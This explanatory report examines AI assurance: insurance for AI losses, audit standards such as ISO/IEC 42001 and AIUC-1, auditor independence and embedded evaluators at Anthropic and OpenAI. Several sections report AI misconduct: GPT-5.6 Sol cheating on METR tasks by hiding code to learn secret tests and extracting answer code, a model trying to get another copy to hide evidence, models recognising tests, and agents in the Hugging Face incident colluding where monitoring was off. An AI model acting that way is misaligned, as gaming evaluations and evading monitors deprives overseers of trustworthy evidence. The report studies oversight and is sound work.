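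The insurers had relied on an exclusion written for conventional warfare, and their dispute with Merck took more than six years to resolve. Lloyd's has since told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks explicitly. FDD notes that American courts still haven't settled what counts as cyber war. Courts may find the phrase "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" just as hard to apply, especially when nearly every office program contains some AI.

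### What nuclear insurance can and can't teach

Even a perfectly informed insurer would not have enough money to cover the worst AI disasters. Damage of $1 trillion would be more than sixty times what the world paid for cyber insurance in 2025. Insurers would never promise that much. They limit each policy, which also weakens their interest in safety. If a developer has $500 million of cover, its insurer loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $1 trillion one. The insurer would pay for audits to prevent common, moderate-sized accidents before it paid to look for a rare catastrophe.

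The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers together would cover only about $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of large reactors buy as much insurance as the private market offered. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped what victims could claim at the sum of the insurance and the government money.

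Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. Today an operator carries $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large American reactor share the bill, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. That makes about $16 billion available, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any costs above that.

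The shared bill gives every operator a reason to care how well the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up their own inspection body, and the industry's mutual insurer for property damage takes that body's ratings into account. This shared incentive is the most promising part of the precedent for AI assurance. If ten frontier developers each had to pay up to $5 billion after a disaster at any of them, together they could provide up to $50 billion for victims. Each would also have a strong interest in making sure that its rivals had good auditors.

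But insurance probably isn't the main reason reactors are fairly safe. A federal regulator licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site and can shut a plant down. The cap on liability also works against safety, since it relieves the operator of paying for the largest accidents. And nuclear operators can split a bill across more than ninety reactors, whereas a pool of AI developers would be small, and its members could all lose much of their value at once if a disaster turned the public against AI.

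Terrorism insurance is a more recent example. Insurers largely stopped offering it after the attacks of September 11, and a 2002 law required them to sell it again, with the government sharing the largest losses. FDD wants a similar programme for cyberattacks. Insurers would pay the first part of the losses and a small share of the rest, and after a payout the government would recover its money through a surcharge on policies. Woods and Moore opposed a cyber backstop in 2020 because the problem then was low demand for insurance, not insurers refusing to sell it. AI may be different if the exclusions keep spreading, but it would be sensible to see first whether private insurers cover the excluded risks.

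If a government agrees to pay for the worst AI losses, it can ask for a lot in return. FDD would require insurers to share anonymous data on incidents and the victims' security controls, which researchers have rarely been able to get. A government could also require frontier developers to have a yearly audit and let officials read the full report. Illinois doesn't explicitly give its officials that right, but a developer would find it harder to refuse a government that was covering its losses.

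## Can auditors measure what matters?

Most of what auditors check today is easier to establish than whether an AI system is safe. But an insurer or a court that relies on an audit assumes that auditors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

### A process, a control and a safe system

Suppose an auditor visits the company that sells the bank its refund agent. The seller's written procedure for updates requires an engineer to assess the risks and a manager to sign the assessment. The auditor reads the procedure and finds the signatures, which shows that a management process exists.

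To test the rule that a human approves any refund above £500, the auditor picks 40 such refunds from the past six months and finds an approval for every one. The auditor then tries to issue a £600 refund without approval and fails. This is good evidence that the control works.

A month later a criminal opens 50 disputes for £400 each. The agent accepts all 50 invented stories and pays out £20,000 without human review. The system was unsafe from the start, even though the process still exists and the control still works. To discover this beforehand, the auditor would have had to think of the attack or test how readily the agent accepts a false story.

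An auditor can check a process by using documents and interviews, and a control by sampling records. But to judge whether a system is safe, the auditor has to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried yet.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about process. To get the certificate, a company needs a policy on AI, named people responsible for it, and a regular way of assessing the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether it works in practice. The second stage includes some testing of controls, but the auditor is judging how the company manages risk and doesn't try to trick the refund agent.

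Accredited certification is new. America's accreditation body, ANAB, first accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that got its own accreditation the following May. Britain's UKAS was still running its pilot a year after ANAB's first accreditation, but the British Standards Institution (BSI) now lists UKAS among three bodies that have accredited it. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers themselves. BSI warned of a shortage of qualified auditors when it launched the standard in Britain, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*.

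AIUC-1, which the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, focuses more on the agent itself. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Some requirements cover hidden instructions that trick an agent, and others cover agents using tools without permission.

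An auditor at Schellman describes the steps (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*). AIUC looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and helps to fill them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it makes things up, leaks data, misuses its tools or produces harmful output. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from another certified company, says it stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months.

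| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 (Type 2) | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages its AI | A service company's controls over security and related matters | Particular AI agents and the controls around them |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and records | Samples of records covering several months | Documents and records, plus attacks on the agent |
| Repeat checks | Audit every year, new certificate after three | Usually a new report every year | Audit every year, technical tests every three months |
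| Best evidence of | A process | Working controls | Working controls, with some evidence about the agent's behaviour |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates since the days of SAS 70, thinks buyers should treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but read it carefully. He points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A seller could certify a simple agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds. The seller can also meet some requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone, so part of the certificate may be only a process check.

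In October 2026, AIUC and the accountants' body behind SOC 2 announced the combined offering that Desai described. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 doesn't cover the risks specific to agents. A SOC 2 auditor can check who can raise the refund agent's £500 limit, while AIUC can test whether a customer can talk the agent into ignoring it. But "comprehensive" is too strong, because neither half would show the bank how the frontier developer trained the underlying model. The accountants' body is also reconsidering the SOC 2 criteria and opened a public consultation the same month (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

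Early holders of the AIUC-1 certificate often cite how many tests their agents went through. ElevenLabs reports 5,835, and KPMG (2026), the first Big Four accounting firm to get the certificate, reports more than 900 for a platform it developed.

These numbers are less reassuring than they sound. If an agent passed 5,835 tests without failing, and the tests were a fair sample of what it would meet in use, its failure rate would very probably be below about 1 in 1,900. (Dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence.) At that rate, an agent that handles a million conversations a month could still fail about 500 times a month. After only 900 clean tests, it could fail more than 3,000 times. The bank might tolerate 500 bad refunds, but the tests aren't a fair sample, because criminals will look for tricks that the testers didn't try.

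### What the four AI Assurance Levels mean

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose deal directly with whether a frontier developer's systems and practices are safe. A level describes how sure the auditor can be, not how well the developer did, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence that the developer's safeguards are terrible.

The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

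| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months at least | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, past incidents | $1 million or more |
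| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of that, plus the hardware and records that nobody can secretly alter | Several million dollars a year |

In the earlier example, a developer promises to monitor every internal test of a model's hacking skills. How much an auditor could find out about this promise depends on the level.

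At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, spends some time trying to get past the safeguards, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. It might notice that the company has no written rule on monitoring, but it would probably miss engineers ignoring a rule that exists, because it mostly takes the company's word. It might conclude that in three weeks it found no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion covers one system and soon goes out of date. Some other fields wouldn't count such a short engagement as an audit.

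An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It would sample the hacking tests, check the logs to see whether the monitoring was running, and ask engineers as well as managers what usually happens. It would also repeat some of the company's own evaluations, look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, and check that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This should catch carelessness in the tests it sampled, but the auditor could still miss a fault in the others or a training run the company kept secret.

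At AAL-3, the auditor would watch the tests as they happened. It would also track the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the figures. Auditors would stay for years, someone other than the developer would pay them, and a certificate would lapse automatically when something important changed. These measures would expose most attempts to hide things, but a developer could still hide them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

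AAL-4 assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, take apart samples of computer hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind situations such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

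As of December 2025, the most thorough work was at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments.

METR's exercise with four developers in early 2026 examined their most capable internal models. That scope is broader than a check on one product, but the four-week window is more typical of AAL-1. The METR team now working inside Anthropic has a better chance of reaching AAL-2, because it can stay long enough to compare the company's documents with what its staff do.

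If each audit cost $1 million, yearly AAL-2 audits of ten developers under Illinois's law would bring in $10 million a year, a fifth of the earlier guess for that market.

### Did security certificates track security?

Websites with the early internet's best-known seal of approval were less safe than those without it, although shoppers expect a seal to mean that a site is safer.

TRUSTe gave its seal to websites that met its privacy rules. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School compared certified sites with the others on a list of more than 500,000 popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for dangers such as spyware and spam. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest (Edelman, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites (Edelman, *Adverse Selection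 in Online “Trust” Certifications*).

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious shops gain much more from a seal than shops that everyone already trusts, and TRUSTe didn't check applicants closely enough to keep the dubious ones out. TRUSTe (2006) replied that about 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. This doesn't really answer the criticism, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution, but the choice of ratings is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

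It would be harder to do the same for ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Anyone can visit a website, but companies often don't disclose breaches unless a law requires it. Certified companies also tend to have big customers and a lot of valuable data, so attackers have more reason to target them, and these companies may be better at noticing attacks. A simple count of breaches could therefore make a useful certificate look harmful.

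A better study would compare breaches, before and after certification, at suppliers that got certified only because a large customer suddenly demanded it with breaches at similar suppliers whose customers made no such demand. Insurers have much of the data. Marsh McLennan could match its clients' claims to certificates, as it did to controls. Its finding on multi-factor authentication suggests one way a certificate could mislead, since an auditor who examines only a sample of systems can easily miss one without multi-factor authentication.

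### The allegations against Delve

All this assumes that someone actually did the audit. In March 2026 an anonymous Substack writer accused Delve, a San Francisco start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and other certificates, of arranging fake ones. According to Inc., the writer alleged that Delve invented evidence of security controls, produced identical audit reports and passed the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493.

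Delve disputes the claims and says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, since every SOC 2 auditor works from the same criteria, but they wouldn't explain invented evidence, which is the more serious accusation. Several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. Delve has also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to Infinity Compliance.

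Even if the worst claims turn out to be false, the case shows that many buyers barely look at these reports. A bank that had compared reports from two of Delve's customers could have noticed the similarity and asked about it. Accountants were also worried about the trade, and in April the Journal of Accountancy (2026) discussed technology companies that promise "fast and easy" SOC reports. According to CertPro, the accountants' body said that from June it would expand its oversight of peer reviews for SOC 2 engagements, in which accounting firms check each other's work.

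AIUC-1 has some protection against this kind of fraud because AIUC, rather than the auditor, runs the technical tests. ISO/IEC 42001 is more exposed because its evidence consists largely of policies and records, which a language model can now write quickly.

### Three scores for one model

An honest and competent assessor can still fail to get a clear answer about an AI model. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR an interface to the final model and to a version without guardrails, let it read the model's raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire. This is close to the access AAL-1 calls for.

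METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving the model software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would take, and working out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly when METR evaluated it. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR caught it cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and its score depended heavily on how METR handled the cheating.

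| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure, nearly seven weeks of working time, is about 24 times the lowest, a day and a half. Excluding the cases of cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

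The best way to count cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A company considering using the model to write software should count cheating as failure, because it wants working software. Someone worried about cyberattacks shouldn't be much reassured by the 11.3-hour figure, since breaking into the grading system also takes skill. But stealing the answer to a 200-hour task doesn't show that a model can do 200 hours of work.

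Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. The law would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method, but it would under either of the others. Lawyers would dispute whether the rule applied. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a developer might be able to change a model's score without changing the model.

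METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

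### A clean result can be a bad sign

Finding fewer exceptions than last year is usually good news in a financial audit, but METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the model might simply have learned to avoid detection. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave fairly openly, and OpenAI told it about other incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because OpenAI would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies as well.

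Models can often tell when they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models also respond to who seems to be asking. They gave models the same tasks but changed the user's identity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models that thought they were talking to an AI lab's employees tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so an auditor can't tell from the chain of thought whether a model has recognised someone.

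Staff also behave better when auditors are in the building, but a firewall works the same way whether or not they are there, and a SOC 2 auditor can check records from before the visit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants AI auditors to do something similar by sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both have a point. Samples from real use would have shown the bank that its agent was paying out on suspicious £400 claims, though only after the first few had gone through. A rare and disastrous failure might not appear in a sample until it was too late.

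### The model the auditor saw may not be the one in use

AI products change much more often than certificates do. If the seller updates its refund agent every two weeks, the agent will go through six or seven versions between quarterly AIUC-1 tests. A buyer can ask for the latest test results, as Zeltser recommends, but even those may describe a version the seller has since replaced.

The agent can change even when the model inside it stays the same. The seller might rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter, give it access to another database or send simple questions to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors might review management and safety culture once or twice a year and look at new models when the developer releases them. Software would monitor settings and behaviour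 continuously. Security companies have sold this kind of automatic monitoring for years, so an AI auditing industry could build on their work.

A careful audit of one part can also mislead people about the whole. In June, METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments among the good signs. In July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in tests where OpenAI's software for monitoring models' reasoning wasn't running. METR had said nothing about those tests, but a reader could easily have assumed OpenAI's monitoring covered them. Similarly, a developer might guard its public chatbot well but protect the model's files poorly. A thief who copied the files could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had praised.

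### How high should the pass mark be?

With enough data, the bank can choose its own pass mark for the refund agent. If wrong refunds cost it £30,000 a month and the agent saves £200,000 in wages, it will probably keep the agent. It can also compare the agent with its human staff, who make mistakes too.

Auditors can't do a similar calculation for the dangers that frontier developers worry about. NetChoice's question about whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is unreasonable still has no agreed answer, and testing alone couldn't establish a probability that small. By the same rule of thumb, showing that a model causes a disaster less than once in a million uses would take about three million realistic trials without one, and nobody can stage that many realistic opportunities to start an epidemic.

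Auditors of frontier developers therefore have to combine tests with arguments. They might accept that a model is safe enough because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, or because safeguards would stop it if it tried. Each argument depends on assumptions that an auditor can examine but not fully prove, and two competent auditors may disagree about them. Financial auditors also disagree about valuations, but they have shared rules for handling those disagreements. AI auditors have no such rules yet, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

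### Security certified processes first too

People who want AI assurance to start now can fairly reply that information security didn't wait for perfect measurement either. Tens of thousands of organisations bought ISO/IEC 27001 certificates while insurers were still largely guessing what an attack would cost. Studies of insurance claims still differ on which controls work best. Security auditors checked processes and controls because those were what they could check, and the industry grew despite the poor measurement.

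This is convincing as a prediction about the size of the market. Large customers can demand AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 from their suppliers without knowing whether certified agents fail less often, as they did with SOC 2.

It is also fairly convincing about the everyday safety of AI products. Many failures come from carelessness, such as forgetting to switch on a safeguard, and auditors already know how to look for that. A bank whose AI agent handles thousands of refunds a day also sees enough mistakes to learn within months which controls reduce them.

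The reply is much weaker for the risk that a model deceives its developer or escapes from its control. Security auditors could see why most of their controls should help. Closing a former employee's account, for example, removes one way into a company's systems, whether or not anyone has measured the effect on breaches. AI researchers can't yet explain in the same way why a particular kind of training should make a model honest. Security companies could also hire penetration testers, who either got in or didn't. A deceptive model might behave differently when tested, which a network wouldn't do.

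Information security practitioners also had many failures to learn from, but AI developers have to prevent the disasters that Illinois's law covers from happening even once.

For ordinary agents, AIUC may be able to produce better evidence than information security had at the same age, because it both tests agents and insures them. It could check whether agents that did badly on a given test later cost it more in claims. It will have few uncertified agents for comparison, since its cover is linked to certification, but it could still learn which tests predict losses and drop the rest. It should publish the results, including unfavorable ones, so that the bank knows which parts of an AIUC-1 report to rely on.

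## Can paid auditors be independent, and do they see enough?

An assessor who knows what to test may still have reasons to go easy on the company. The company normally chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire it again. A frontier developer also decides what the assessor may look at and how much of the result to publish.

### Shopping for an easy assessment

Suppose the company that sells the refund agent asks three firms to bid for the assessment the bank wants. The first firm wants eight weeks and a copy of every log. The second wants five weeks. The third wants three weeks, charges the least and mentions that none of its clients has ever failed. Even honest managers might choose the third firm, because they have a launch date to meet and the bank has only asked for a report. After a few years of losing bids this way, the first firm either goes out of business or starts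 asking for less time and fewer logs.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who studied the economics of security, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a vendor paying for its own Common Criteria evaluation would look for the laboratory least likely to cause trouble. That might be the one that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or worked the fastest. Governments licensed the laboratories, and the threat of losing the licence was supposed to keep them strict, but Anderson doubted that it did. A bad evaluation hurt the product's users, who had no part in choosing the laboratory.

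In 2008 Anderson, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch examined two PIN terminals widely used in British shops. Both models had passed a security evaluation, but the researchers showed that a criminal could tap the card data inside them with simple tools, in one case little more than a paper clip. The card industry would not publish the evaluation reports, so outsiders couldn't find out whether the evaluators had missed the weakness or accepted it.

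### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid itself.

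The researchers worked with the state's regulator for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever it reported.
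- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also had independent measurements from plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. The old system was thoroughly corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, a common kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the independent measurements showed 59%.

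Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. Some firms audited plants under both systems, and these firms reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had reason to fear the regulator because it could order a plant to close.

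The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much either random assignment or the back-checks would have achieved alone. The back-checks worked because two honest people using the same instrument should get similar readings. But two honest evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol could report time horizons as different as 11 and 71 hours.

Still, most of it would transfer fairly well to companies like the refund agent's seller. There are thousands of them, many firms could assess them, and a second team could easily repeat a sample of the tests. It would be harder to transfer to frontier developers, because there are perhaps ten of them and only a few organisations can assess them.

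### Why evaluators want a desk inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an evaluator can't learn much about those by asking the model questions.

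Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company, so it benefits if people accept this argument. But the incident supports the argument, because an evaluator working inside OpenAI in May could have asked why agents in separate tests were leaving each other messages.

Anthropic has gone furthest so far. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian-language report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the METR team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

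Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than the earlier ones. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, with none of the newer access. Anthropic made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

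### Anthropic pays Accenture

Accenture takes a fee from Anthropic, but METR does not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that evaluators shouldn't be paid this way. Anthropic would prefer government or pooled funding, but neither exists yet.

Anthropic's October announcement lists Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, and the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The criteria for evaluators in the announcement include holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is also a big customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture published a damning report, it could lose the evaluation work and annoy a supplier that its own programmers depend on.

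A client that provides little of a firm's revenue can still matter a great deal to the people who audit it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, together less than 1% of its revenue. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron depended on it heavily, and they were the ones who had to object to its accounts. Anthropic would likewise provide little of Accenture's revenue, which is around $70 billion a year. Even $200 million would be about 0.3% of the total. To judge Accenture's independence, it would be more useful to know how much of the evaluation team's budget comes from Anthropic, and whether that team's managers also have to sell Anthropic's products to clients.

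Accenture has more to lose than a small charity if it puts its name to a bad evaluation, because its other businesses would suffer. That might not be enough to make it strict, since Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to protect when it approved Enron's misstated accounts.

### The evidence that METR couldn't publish

In its biggest project inside Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse the data.

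METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The public can see these conclusions but not most of the evidence that led to them. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

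Redaction does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might arrive at 1.3 instead of 2, but they can't examine the data.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In October it announced far narrower categories for redaction, but the work began in August, so the older terms may have applied to all of it. METR's next report from inside Anthropic should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

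A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepts that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and describes the decision as a trade-off that the company keeps assessing.

Anthropic's reason is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make AI less safe. But a committee of MPs, or a few officials with security clearance, could read a report in confidence, just as bank examiners see confidential material every day. In Gujarat, back-checks kept the auditors honest, but nobody can back-check METR's work as long as Anthropic is the only other party with the evidence.

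### OpenAI's four agreements

After Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots. The table shows what each organisation will do, based mostly on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

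| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, on a handful of models |
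| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is glad that OpenAI made these agreements without being forced to, and thinks it picked good partners. He also thinks the agreements clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge, which looks to him like a retreat. He hopes OpenAI is using the pilots as a step toward something better.

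That seems right, since one of the four assessors has written the same thing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Other researchers criticised the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

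The limits on conversation in Apollo's rules could keep it from hearing about problems. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns that the software monitoring an internal test was off for a weekend, and wants to tell Apollo. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer in advance, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI would then find out who wanted to talk, so few engineers with something embarrassing to report would go ahead.

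Even if OpenAI has approved the engineer and Apollo hears the whole story, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, perhaps in the logs. This protection against gossip is reasonable, since an engineer can be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

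OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding looks bad. Transluce has accepted a tougher restriction and won't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that worry people most. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so at least one group above OpenAI's managers can compare it with the published version, although the committee isn't an outside body.

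Goodfire has a different role, writing mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that refused that much money may well be independent in spirit. But OpenAI might make another offer, and in accounting, an assessor that its client might buy would not qualify as independent.

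### Six days with 70,000 messages

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is the best example so far of what outsiders can and can't do in an emergency. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A month earlier, METR had published a list of the questions a thorough investigation of such incidents should answer and the access it might need.

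The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They wanted to know how agents that should have been isolated from one another had cooperated, and what the agents' written reasoning showed about their motives. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents had pursued goals together that none could have achieved alone.

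If three people had each read for ten hours a day for six days, they would have had 180 hours in total, or about nine seconds to read and think about each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files. The material also included each agent's own record of its reasoning and actions.

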